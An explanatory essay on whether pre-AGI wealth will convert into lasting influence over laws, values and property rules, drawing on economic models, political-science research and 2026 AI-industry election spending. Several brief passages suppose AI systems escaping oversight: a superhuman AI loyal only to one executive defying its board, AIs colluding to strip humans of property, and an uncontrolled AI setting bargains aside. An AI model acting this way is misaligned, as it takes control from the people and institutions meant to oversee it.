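# Pre-transition wealth as influence over governance and values after AGI

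## Why wealth might still buy influence when it no longer buys comfort

Pre-transition wealth is the money, shares, land and other assets that people and organizations hold before artificial intelligence takes over nearly all human work. Economists, philosophers and people in the AI industry disagree about what it will be worth afterwards. Some expect AI to make goods so plentiful that a fortune will do little for its owner. Others agree that goods will be plentiful but think a fortune will still matter, because its owner can use it to influence which laws, moral views and property rules emerge from the transition, and some of those may last a very long time.

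Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work humans can do, and the transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to replacing nearly all of it. Labor is human effort, mental or physical, that produces something of value. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and the power of ordinary people, uses "capital" to mean both the things people build for use in production (factories, data centers, software) and the money that can pay for them.

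The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers. In the developed world it has moved between 20 and 40 percent, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The standard explanation, which Trammell follows, is that capital needs workers to use it. A third hammer adds little for a person with two hands, so accumulating capital has tended to make capital cheaper and raise wages. Once machines can do all the work that people did, that limit disappears and the capital share climbs toward 100 percent. People then live on what they own and whatever a government or benefactor gives them.

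### The case that savings will not matter

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has given the popular version of the argument that people will not need wealth to live comfortably. In January 2026 he told the podcast host Peter Diamandis that people should not worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because AI and robots will remove any limit on goods and services (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). In June, as SpaceX's stock-market debut took his net worth past $1.1 trillion, he said that money itself would at some point stop being relevant.

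The claim that money will disappear is weaker than the claim that money will remain but having more of it will hardly improve anyone's life. Money could disappear as a means of exchange if a single AI planned the whole economy. But if many people, firms and AI systems still trade with each other, they will want prices, because prices carry information. The Intelligence Curse also points out that even great abundance is finite, so someone or something has to allocate it.

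Economists often model the diminishing benefit of extra consumption with logarithmic utility, u(c) = ln c, in which a person's welfare is the logarithm of what they consume. For someone who lives on $1 a day, moving to $1,000 a day adds ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units of welfare. Moving from $1,000 to $1,000,000 a day adds the same 6.9 units, although it takes an extra $999,000 a day rather than $999.

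Now suppose that after the transition everybody receives the equivalent of $10,000 a day, and one person's savings yield another $500. The savings add ln 1.05, or about 0.05 units a day. If the saver gave up a tenth of their consumption to build those savings, they lost about 0.105 units on each day of saving, roughly twice what they gain on each later day. They end up worse off unless the later period is more than about twice as long as the saving period.

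In that example, though, savings matter little mainly because the public payment is twenty times their yield, and logarithmic utility contributes less than it seems to. Under logarithmic utility, the gain from extra consumption depends only on the ratio of new to old consumption, so doubling it adds 0.69 whether it goes from $100 to $200 or from $1 million to $2 million. If savings grow along with the economy and the public payment stays small, savings matter as much as they do now. Extra money becomes nearly worthless regardless of the ratios only if welfare flattens faster than a logarithm.

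When the economist Charles Jones weighed the growth AI might bring against the risk that it causes human extinction, he found that the answer also depends on the utility curve. With logarithmic utility, his models favor accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for very large gains in consumption. When the coefficient of risk aversion, which governs how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 2 or more, welfare has a ceiling and the models favor taking less risk. At exactly 2, welfare is −1/c (plus a constant), so going from $1 to $1,000 adds 0.999, and going from $1,000 to any larger fortune adds less than 0.001. Jones does not claim to know which curve is right, so the case against saving is uncertain too.

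The argument that extra wealth will stop buying comfort also depends on what there will be to buy. In the comments on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a much-debated 2024 essay, one person argues that owning a whole planet would improve a person's life very little over owning half of one. Another replies that the difference would matter if resources could buy a longer life, and a third adds that money might also come to buy intelligence, health and energy. This is speculation about products that do not exist, but it leaves the argument open to doubt.

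Scott Alexander makes an extreme version of the argument in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. It addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they have only a few years to get rich before their place in society becomes permanent. Most futures, he thinks, end in either annihilation or plenty for all. Even if a few oligarchs end up owning everything, he expects some to share, since Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has pledged 10 percent of his wealth to the less fortunate. The worst case in that scenario is owning a habitable moon in one of Amodei's galaxies, and a lifetime of striving would only get you a slightly bigger one. A commenter on the 2024 essay finds this too trusting, because generosity toward distant strangers depends on cultural habits that AI may well disrupt. Alexander himself advises people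 to use the years before the transition to make a mark on the world, so he values influence highly but doubts that hoarding money is the way to get it.

### Influence is rival

Economists call a good rival when one party's use of it leaves less for others. In an abundant economy, one person's comfort takes almost nothing from anyone else's, but one person's influence over a law still reduces other people's. A country has one inheritance tax at a time, so a family that gets the rate lowered defeats whoever wanted it raised. Growth does not ease this competition, because an economy a thousand times larger still has one inheritance tax and about as many seats in parliament.

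The influence argument therefore depends on wealth share (one holder's wealth as a fraction of all wealth), while the comfort argument depends on absolute wealth. Another commenter on the 2024 essay puts world wealth at about $500 trillion, which makes $1 million two billionths of the total. If every asset grew a thousandfold, the millionaire would become a billionaire and could live however they pleased, but would still hold two billionths. Musk's $1.1 trillion is about 0.2 percent of the same $500 trillion. The influence argument thus applies to very large fortunes, foundations and pools of money with a common purpose, and has little relevance to an ordinary saver acting alone.

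Asked about his trillion dollars, Elon Musk said that it only represented a percentage of the companies he had built (Rogelberg 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’*). A percentage of a company normally comes with votes on who runs it. If the company makes the robots, those votes could matter a good deal even when nobody needs the dividends.

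The two arguments have opposite implications for saving. On the comfort side, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that people who expect to be much richer soon will want to borrow and spend now, so real interest rates should rise before the technology arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) adds competition over relative wealth. In its model, AI replaces all human workers at once, and each household's share of the AI workforce is proportional to its wealth at that moment raised to a power λ. If there are two households and one is twice as rich as the other, the richer one gets two-thirds when λ = 1, four-fifths when λ = 2 and sixteen-seventeenths when λ = 4. Multiplying both fortunes by a thousand leaves these shares unchanged. Households save more to get ahead of one another,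 but because they all do so, none gains an advantage and all consume less than they would have liked. One-year interest rates reach 10 to 16 percent when λ = 1, compared with about 3 percent without the competition.

Maresca assumes in the model that wealth decides the allocation, and leaves open whether markets or politics would bring this about. But the logic of the contest also applies to influence, where one side's gain is by definition the other's loss.

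The Intelligence Curse makes the bolder claim that money will buy real-world results better than it ever has. Today the hard part of turning money into results is hiring. Talent is rare, people without it are bad at spotting it, and the most gifted often care more about their work than about pay. AI workers can be copied, their quality is easier to judge, and they will take on any task within the limits of their training. If that is right, a rich person with a political aim would no longer have to find and persuade brilliant organizers. Neither would any rival with money, so the size of each side's budget would matter more than the skill of its people.

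The essay behind that chapter is L Rudolf L (2024), *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He later complained that readers took it for savings advice. He was worried that states and firms would have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer need.

How much a holder gains from wealth also depends on what they want. Someone whose aims are widely shared can expect others to fund them anyway, so a private fortune adds most for a holder whose aims differ from those of whoever would otherwise be in charge. This is a reason to doubt that wealth's influence is mostly philanthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recognized the problem when he said that a company that built AGI might capture all future value in the reachable universe. Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes him as saying that this "is for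 sure not okay for one group of investors to have." His objection makes sense only if the investors would get more than a comfortable life.

### Institutions, values and resource rules

Influence over institutions means a say in who holds power and how others can remove them. It might come from shaping an electoral law, a method of appointing judges or the charter of a leading AI developer. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the operating company and can replace any of them at any time. Anyone who could pick the foundation's board would have a power over the company that ordinary shareholders lack.

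Values are the goals and moral views that guide how people, and perhaps AI systems, use what they have. A donor who shaped them might leave behind a school of thought, a curriculum, or a sentence in a document that sets out how an AI model should behave, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec. Researchers dispute how deeply training on such a document affects a model, so the sentence may have much less influence than it seems to.

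Rules about resources determine who may own or use them. The Outer Space Treaty bars nations from claiming sovereignty over the Moon and other celestial bodies, and Pirate Wires' *Breaking the Outer Space Treaty* argues that it holds back exploration. Anyone who hopes to buy an asteroid after the transition has a stake in that treaty, whatever asteroids cost.

### Legal power, actual power and time

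De jure power is political power that the law grants, such as a vote or an office. De facto power comes from money, organization or force. *Ukrainian-style oligarchic economies* (2025) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Winters's definition of oligarchs as people who exert control mainly through wealth. Many never run for office and work through the parties they finance. One kind of power can also produce the other. Trammell discusses the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account, in which democracy spread because industrial work first gave many people economic power, and political power followed.

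Wealth is partly a legal fact, and *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases its objection on this. It argues that property rights are entries in government databases and hold only while someone with enough force stands behind them. Its example is a chief executive with a superhuman AI loyal only to him, who would hardly step down because the board produced a document. Alexander replies in the comments that developers are more likely to build an AI that follows its published rules, that staff, shareholders and the government would resist a secret rewrite, and that in the rush nobody may have time to abolish money. Neither the post nor the reply gives evidence for its scenarios.

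Influence also differs in how long it lasts. A donor who helps a candidate win buys at most a few years of influence, which can end at the next election. Lock-in is a state in which some institution or distribution of power becomes extremely hard to change, and value lock-in is the same thing for goals and moral views. Great fortunes have seldom produced anything close to lock-in, partly because wars and spendthrift heirs broke them up. AI might remove some of these obstacles, for instance if software could carry out a founder's wishes indefinitely.

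For pre-transition wealth to shape the far future, four conditions must all hold. If each had a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 6 percent of the time; at 80 percent each, they would hold about 41 percent of the time. These numbers only illustrate how quickly the combined probability falls as conditions are added, and each condition can also hold in part.

1. **Does the wealth survive?** Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, begins with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls today's resources controls what those resources produce. The French nobility lost much of theirs to revolutionaries, and a contributor to *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* worries about a quieter loss, in which some owners rewrite the law until the others have nothing. Will a holder's share come through taxation, theft,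 war and rewritten contracts?
2. **Does it convert?** Can money be turned into a say over laws, institutions or beliefs, and at what price once rivals are spending too?
3. **Does the result last?** Will the law, charter or doctrine outlive the people who paid for it, and will later generations read it as they meant it?
4. **Does a stronger actor override it?** A government, an AI developer, whoever holds the computing power, or an AI system that no one controls might each be able to set the bargain aside. Would any of them want to?

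## How a share of wealth can become a lasting share of resources

The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on today's world. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that human-level AI could change this, and that the distribution of resources soon after its arrival might matter for a very long time.

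In his naive model, whoever controls today's resources controls what they produce. He defines control in terms of values rather than owners, so a value controls a resource if somebody is using the resource to serve it. Selfishness counts as a value, as does a moral theory. People with patient values reinvest everything. Others consume part of what they have, so their share falls every year until nearly all resources serve patient values and the shares stabilize. In such a world, someone who acquired 1 percent of all resources and reinvested them could expect to hold about 1 percent indefinitely.

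Real economies look nothing like this. Christiano's main explanation is that people are the most important resource and nobody can own the next generation of them. If 1 percent of people today share some set of values, the percentage among their grandchildren's generation could be almost anything, because parents and teachers pass values on so unreliably. He thinks machine workers would differ because their makers could probably choose their values directly, eventually.

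Wages also dilute an owner's position. Someone with 1 percent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 percent of world output, because most output goes to workers. Once machines do the work, the same person also owns about 1 percent of the workforce and collects what it earns. Owners also die, and the managers who succeed them never want quite the same things. A machine manager could share its predecessor's values exactly, and might stay in the job forever once technology stops changing much.

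Governments today tax large fortunes and redistribute the money. Christiano supposes that machine intelligences, being as persuasive and sympathetic as humans, might win political representation. An owner whose values were shared by 1 percent of them would then have no special reason to fear redistribution. This is the weakest step in his argument, because it requires human voters to accept a large new group of voters whose opinions their owners selected.

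Christiano also considers bad luck. If accidents simply destroy things, everyone's wealth grows a little more slowly and shares stay the same. If one owner's loss is another's windfall, then the chance of receiving a windfall is a kind of asset, and someone who owns x percent of the machines owns x percent of those chances. This argument works for many small losses spread over everyone, but not for an owner who loses a whole fortune in a single seizure. Christiano found his conclusion plausible but far from certain, and he worried that the transition to AGI might also pass much of the future to machines with values alien to ours.

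### The arithmetic of shares

Let s be a holder's share of all wealth, g the rate at which the holder's wealth grows, and G the average growth rate of all wealth, with each fortune weighted by its size. Then

ds/dt = s(g − G)

because a ratio grows at the rate of its numerator minus the rate of its denominator. Growth that everyone enjoys cancels out.

A small difference in growth rates can greatly change shares of wealth if it lasts. If someone starts with 0.1 percent of the world's wealth, and their fortune grows 20 percent a year while everyone else's grows 15 percent, they will own roughly 0.8 percent of the total after 50 years, 6.6 percent after 100 years, and half after about 162 years.

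The fortune grows at roughly its rate of return minus the fractions the holder spends, pays in tax or loses. If a government took 5 percent of only this fortune at the end of each year, the fortune's annual growth would drop from 20 percent to 14 percent, below the 15 percent for everyone else. After 50 years the holder's share would be about 0.065 percent, less than at the start.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an Astral Codex Ten reply to the 2024 essay by L Rudolf L, Scott Alexander examines an argument about the case in which nobody has an edge. AI will found and run businesses, which closes the usual route from poverty to riches, and everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisors. On this argument, all capital earns the same return, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly as the transition left it, however fast the economy grows.

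On this account, the distribution of wealth that becomes fixed may differ from today's. Alexander notes that shares in AI companies might rise by orders of magnitude relative to everything else just before then. A family with 0.1 percent of world wealth in farmland could keep all its land and still fall to 0.01 percent if the land's value stayed flat while the value of everything else grew tenfold.

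Alexander also points out that a frozen distribution would rank people by age. Suppose returns are a thousandfold in the first year and everyone receives a public payment of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a billionaire has a trillion, so the ratio between them is still 40,000 to one. But anyone born a thousand years later starts with only the $50,000, and is far poorer than even the formerly poor of the first generation. He suspects that this gap between generations may be more interesting than the gap within the first one.

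### When machines stop needing workers

In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel ask how far the economist Thomas Piketty's theory of inequality would apply after full automation. Piketty argued in 2013 that, without redistribution or shocks such as large wars, the rich tend to get ever further ahead of everyone else because they save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital and labor were complements, but will probably be right about a future in which they are substitutes.

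How capital's share of income changes as machines accumulate depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. Suppose capital earns a third of national income, and machines per worker then quadruple. In the standard constant-elasticity model, an elasticity of 0.5 reduces capital's share to 11 percent, because the abundance of machines sharply lowers their price. An elasticity of 2 raises the share to 50 percent, or to 83 percent if machines per worker instead grow a hundredfold. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not readily substitute for labor, at least in the United States. They expect full automation to change that.

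The economist Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), objects that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. Unless machines replace workers perfectly in every task, reaching 100 percent requires capital to keep accumulating without limit, so the next machine must always earn more than depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting. He thinks cutting-edge AI hardware could lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it. With another 3 percent for impatience, returns would have to stay above 33 percent forever. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital earning 70 percent of income, and people can still save from their wages to buy capital.

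This objection is strongest for the transition itself, or for an economy in which people insist on human service. Albrecht discusses only briefly the case of perfect substitution, which is close to the definition of AGI. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, expects people to keep wanting some work because humans did it. In a 2026 podcast that Patel recorded with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Trammell replied to this sort of argument with the example of a Mongolian in the distant past, who might have predicted that people would soon have enough yurts and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers. But new machine-made goods kept arriving, and the share that people spend on singers stayed negligible.

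### Who inherits the earth

Economists summarize inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, which is not used to make computers or robots, while the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded shares held by households.

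Trammell and Patel conclude that income inequality would settle at some high level, such as an illustrative Gini of 0.95, if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction and earned the same return, and nobody suffered wealth shocks. Under those conditions everyone's wealth would grow at the same rate, so shares would stay constant. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing instead, because some people will persistently save more than others and the rich will earn higher returns. For comparison, the highest income Gini on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

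The rich earn higher returns partly because some investments have fixed costs that only large sums can cover. Small firms that grow very fast are usually private while they do it, so the gains go to founders, early employees and large investors. Founders and early employees have often been newcomers, so each generation's new fortunes have partly displaced the old ones. Trammell and Patel expect this displacement to end when AI systems that somebody already owns found the new firms. They also report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

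In the podcast, Trammell was less worried. He said that owning a slice of the whole economy is still not hard, that OpenAI and Anthropic looked likely to go public before long, and that the long trend toward easier investing would probably continue. If he is right, the gap in returns between a rich person and an ordinary saver could be small, and the share equation depends on a lasting gap.

Holders' fortunes also diverge because their attitudes to risk differ. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much of a fortune to put at risk to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. For example, a venture might double the money in a good year and halve it in a bad one, with equal odds, while cash earns nothing. Someone who stakes everything has an expected gain of 25 percent a year, but one good year and one bad year leave them where they began. Someone who stakes half each year, as the Kelly rule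 recommends here, multiplies their wealth by 1.5 and then by 0.75, a gain of 12.5 percent over the two years. Over time, people who stake less than half fall behind this investor, and so do nearly all who stake more, though a few of the latter become far richer.

Trammell and Patel state that if savings rates and opportunities are equal, the probability that roughly Kelly-like investors own at least 99 percent of the world, or any other fraction short of all of it, tends to 1 over time. The theorem doesn't specify how long this would take, and it could be far longer than any present legal system has lasted.

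On this account, the world's resources end up with those who start out richest, are most patient, invest closest to the Kelly rule, and can best commit to keep doing so. Anyone not already among the richest would have to take unusually large risks to catch up, and would probably go bust. Starting wealth would matter for countries too. Poor countries have grown quickly by putting underused labor to work with imported equipment. If they could no longer do this, incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital each country started with. Oil or minerals would help only a little, because natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income.

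### Equal advice

Trammell and Patel assume equal access to AI advice only in the sense that everyone with a given budget gets the best advice that budget can buy. If good advice on investing $1 trillion costs less than a million times as much as good advice on investing $1 million, the trillionaire still has an advantage, because advice takes a smaller share of their wealth. Old investment firms might also keep some private knowledge for a while, though Trammell and Patel expect it to lose its value in a changed world.

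How long an investor's edge in returns lasts matters as much as its size. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) modeled an automating economy in which households' returns differ by about five percentage points (one standard deviation) and each household keeps 92 percent of its edge from one year to the next. Those figures are based on research on actual household wealth. At that rate, a five-point edge shrinks to about two points after ten years and to less than a tenth of a point after fifty. This shrinking edge would less than double a small holder's share, whereas a constant five-point edge would multiply it by eight. To own half the world, a dynasty would need an edge that lasts far longer than investors' edges seem to have lasted so far.

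AIs might also have the advantage in investing. A reader's comment under Trammell and Patel's essay argues that rapid change creates new kinds of capital that no index covers in time, and that AIs will know about them before people do, so the human share of capital falls toward zero. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, grants that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions, including several they never state. But he argues that if AIs are allowed to own property, the best investors will be AIs, and they will end up with nearly everything.

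### Shocks and heirs

In the podcast, Trammell attributed the breakup of past fortunes to dissipation shocks, in which heirs squandered the money or foundations spent it. Patel added that before index funds it was hard even to keep pace with the economy, because a small fraction of the businesses of a century ago accounts for most of the value today, and families that didn't invest in them fell behind. He thinks the Rockefeller heirs might be trillionaires if the family had held an index.

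In Wossnig's simulation without taxes, wealth settles at a Gini of about 0.63, with the top 1 percent holding about 24 percent. That is less unequal than the United States already is on Trammell and Patel's figure. Inequality stops growing because some households die and are replaced by poorer ones, and because wage earners keep buying shares. Full automation would end most of these purchases, and very long lives would end most of the turnover between households.

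Large families also divide fortunes. Alexander notes that a tycoon with four children leaves each of them a quarter, and each grandchild gets a sixteenth if the children also have four each. He suggests that this matters less when returns are very high. High returns would keep the heirs comfortable, but returns that everyone earns do not raise the heirs' shares of world wealth. If a fortune grows 20 percent a year while world wealth grows 15 percent, its share rises about 3.6-fold in 30 years, and dividing it by four leaves each heir with a slightly smaller share than the parent had. The family as a whole has gained, but only if the heirs act together. Alexander adds that some plutocrats will not divide their money, so he does not expect division among heirs to solve the problem.

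An heir could also spend the whole fortune. Trammell and Patel think that this would become the only limit on how long a fortune lasts, and that nobody could recover from it, since there would be no wages to rebuild with. They therefore expect more demand for trusts and other devices that restrict heirs' spending. Imas was less sure that people would keep accumulating wealth, even without spendthrift heirs. He said that titans of industry have historically wanted admiration and built libraries. Patel replied that they did so because they were going to die. Trammell thinks that a few people who never tire of accumulating would be enough for accumulation to continue, since they save more than everyone else and would eventually hold most of the wealth.

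### Confiscation

Even a small yearly risk of losing everything undermines the long-run forecasts. If the holder in the 20 percent example faces a 1 percent chance each year of having the whole fortune expropriated, the chance of keeping it for 50 years is about 61 percent, and the chance of keeping it for the 162 years it takes to own half the world is about 20 percent.

Alexander thinks government intervention is quite likely. Voters who oppose wealth taxes while growth still depends on capitalism may be less generous to rich people who live forever and don't work. Taxes high enough to keep the return on capital below the growth rate would eventually bring equality. In Wossnig's simulations, wealth taxes cut the Gini coefficient from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while income taxes combined with a universal payment left it almost unchanged.

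Mowshowitz doubts that the property system would last long enough for taxes to be the main threat. He argues that throughout history, groups with great wealth and little power have lost their wealth. Humans would be such a group if they owned most things but contributed nothing, and AIs could agree to respect one another's property while taking humans' property. Thompson finds it odd to imagine such capable machines still being governed by the property law of 2025. No one can estimate the probability of either outcome with much confidence, but the 1 percent a year in the example above looks low for a period of such upheaval.

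### From resources to influence

If a holder's share survives all of this, the models show that the holder commands a certain quantity of machines, land and energy. Imas said in the podcast that neither he nor Trammell has any political economy in his models. Trammell and Patel say that highly concentrated capital would bring a worrying concentration of political and military power, but they do not derive this. Christiano's definition of control is also narrower than it may sound. Under his definition, someone who covers 1 percent of the world with monuments to themselves controls that 1 percent, even if they have no say in what happens on the other 99 percent.

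Influence also costs money. If our holder spends 5 percent of the fortune on politics each year, its growth falls from 20 percent to 14, as it did under the tax, and the share shrinks unless the spending brings an offsetting gain, such as lower taxes. In these models, the people whose share grows fastest are those who spend the least, including on politics. Yet Trammell named political, philosophical or religious influence as one reason someone might want to accumulate without limit, and he described the result as an arms race over what society looks like and what people believe.

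Mowshowitz is otherwise relaxed about inequality, but he thinks this conversion of wealth into power is the good argument against inequality. He quotes the startup investor Paul Graham, who used to be able to say that technology billionaires did not tilt elections, pay for pardons or buy news media to promote their views. Graham still thinks most of them would rather refine their gadgets, but he no longer says this of all of them.

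## What money buys in elections, lobbying and ballot measures

Political scientists have spent decades trying to measure, mostly in the United States, the conversion of wealth into political influence that worried Graham. Their best-known result suggests that people with high incomes decide nearly everything, but later work has weakened it considerably.

### Whose opinions predict policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favored a change in national policy. For each question they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, who stood in for the economic elite. They also recorded the positions of 43 interest groups and whether the change happened within four years.

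Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. They then put all three into one regression, which estimates how much the chance of adoption rises with one group's support when the other groups' support stays the same. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is nearly zero. The coefficient for the affluent fell only from 0.81 to 0.76, and the one for interest groups from 0.59 to 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens get the policies they want only when the affluent want them too. Journalists went further and reported that America was an oligarchy.

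The influence of middle-income and rich people is hard to separate because the two groups usually agree. Support for a proposal at the middle of the income distribution has a correlation of 0.94 with support at the 90th percentile. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) therefore counts how often each group got its way instead of using a regression. Majorities of the two groups took the same side on 89.6 percent of the proposals. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a gap that chance could easily produce.

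| | Only the middle wanted the change | Only the rich wanted the change |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 78 | 107 |
| Adopted | 20 (26%) | 40 (37%) |
| Not adopted | 58 (74%) | 67 (63%) |

The rich did somewhat better than the middle class at getting changes adopted, but both groups won mostly by blocking changes. The rich also won some policies a reader might not expect, such as access to the abortion pill RU-486, which a majority of the middle class opposed.

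Bashir (2015) found the same 47 percent success rate for the middle in these 185 cases. He also tested the regression on simulated datasets in which average citizens had substantial influence, and in more than a fifth of them it estimated roughly none. Gilens replied that Bashir had kept only about 5 percent of the datasets he generated, and that his filter tended to keep those in which the public's influence looked weak. Without the filter, and with one other correction, the failure rate fell below 1 percent. The simulation is therefore poor evidence against Gilens and Page, but the 47 percent figure does not depend on it.

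Peter Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), asked why middle earners would put up with politicians who ignored them. In a hypothetical case, 72 percent of middle earners and 60 percent of high earners want more money for schools, while 52 percent of middle earners and 40 percent of high earners want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on each question, but both prefer the school money, so a politician who listened only to the rich would still do roughly what the middle wanted. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, countered that the affluent are twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favor. Enns, in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), answered that this figure came from 5.1 percent of the data, where equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes, or 1.1 percent of all the proposals.

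Gilens had also separately analyzed only the proposals on which two income groups' support differed by more than 10 points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this choice alone can make the poor seem to have no influence. Proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to pass, for whatever reason, and the poor's support for them tends to be low. Proposals that the poor like more have higher support from the poor but pass less often. Within each set, more support from the poor goes with a better chance of adoption, but when the sets are pooled, the difference between them cancels out this pattern, an example of Simpson's paradox. Once Enns allows for that difference, the coefficient for the poor rises from 0.02 to 0.33, and the one for the affluent falls from 0.46 to 0.31.

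When Enns simulated a world in which policy followed only the rich, the corrected method still indicated that the poor had influence, because the two groups' opinions are so similar. These data therefore cannot show whose opinions politicians follow, and Enns does not conclude that rich and poor have equal influence. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, examined 49 Senate votes, taking account of party as well as income, and also judged that other researchers had overstated the influence of the affluent.

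For a question about great fortunes, the bigger problem is that the "elite" in the original finding were people at the 90th percentile of income. A family at that level earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. He suspects that the superrich do have undue influence, but no survey in the dataset has enough of them to test it. So we can't learn much about what a billionaire can buy from either the original finding or its rebuttals, and have to look at political spending itself.

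### Donations and lobbying

The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that if campaign contributions could buy policies worth billions of dollars, companies ought to give far more than they do. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder found that most contributions came from individuals rather than organized interests, that people gave more as their incomes rose, and that giving had not grown as a share of the economy in over a century. Only about one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions change legislators' votes. They concluded that people give mostly to take part in politics, much as they spend money on other things they enjoy.

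Campaign finance changed in 2010, when a Supreme Court ruling opened the way for super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Super PACs accounted for 3 percent of electoral giving in 2009–2010 and 23 percent, or $1.6 billion, in 2017–2018. But even the largest donors spend little compared with what they own. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit (2026). That is about 0.04 percent of his $1.1 trillion, equivalent to a household with $500,000 giving $200. Billionaires now spend far less of their wealth than the 5 percent a year that shrank the holder's share in the last section's example, so they can spend a great deal on politics without their own share shrinking.

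Even if donations rarely buy votes, they may help donors get meetings with officials. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in a field experiment published in 2016. A political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns, and told a randomly chosen group of the offices that the attendees were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told. Because chance determined which offices were told, this is strong evidence that being known as a donor improves access. The experiment does not show that the meetings changed anyone's vote, but someone who can explain a bill's problems to the people who will write it has an advantage.

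Companies mostly pay for this kind of access through lobbying. Karam Kang studied all federal energy legislation in 2007 and 2008, and estimated that lobbying changed a bill's chance of enactment very slightly, yet earned companies an average return of over 130 percent. Such a small effect can be profitable because bills can be worth so much to companies. If a bill is worth $500 million to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.46 percentage points, the company gains $2.3 million on average from that spending.

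Some estimates are much higher. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz calculated in 2009 that companies had received $220 for each dollar they spent lobbying for a 2004 tax break on foreign profits. But they studied a campaign that succeeded, and leaving out failed campaigns inflates the average return. Kang's estimate is more useful because it includes bills that failed.

A 130 percent return on lobbying for a narrow tax provision is also weak evidence of what money can achieve on broader issues. Few people notice a clause about energy credits, and those who do usually have money at stake. A billionaire who wants to change the country's views on animal welfare or inheritance will face opponents who care about the issue and can vote.

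### Campaigns and voters

Kalla and Broockman also studied whether campaigns change voters' minds. In a 2018 paper they combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others. In general elections the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They found two exceptions. Campaigns did persuade voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters. Contacting people long before election day also had an effect, but it faded.

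Most voters in a general election already know which party they prefer. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, and a ballot measure may have no party label, so voters have less to guide their choice and campaigns can persuade them more easily. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns had effects in such contests, but the experiments predate AI systems that can hold persuasive conversations with millions of people.

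Campaign money has effects that experiments on contacting voters do not capture. It can help determine who runs, and a donor's reputation for spending may influence politicians whom the donor never opposes. Both effects were present in the November 2026 elections, and some of the money behind them came from the companies whose technology might bring about the transition.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

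Two networks of committees spent heavily on AI policy in the US congressional elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation. By September it had received $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News (2026). Public First wanted stricter rules. Its affiliate, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, about half of it from Anthropic.

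Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the count. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. These success rates of 85 and 59 percent seem to show that Leading the Future spent its money better.

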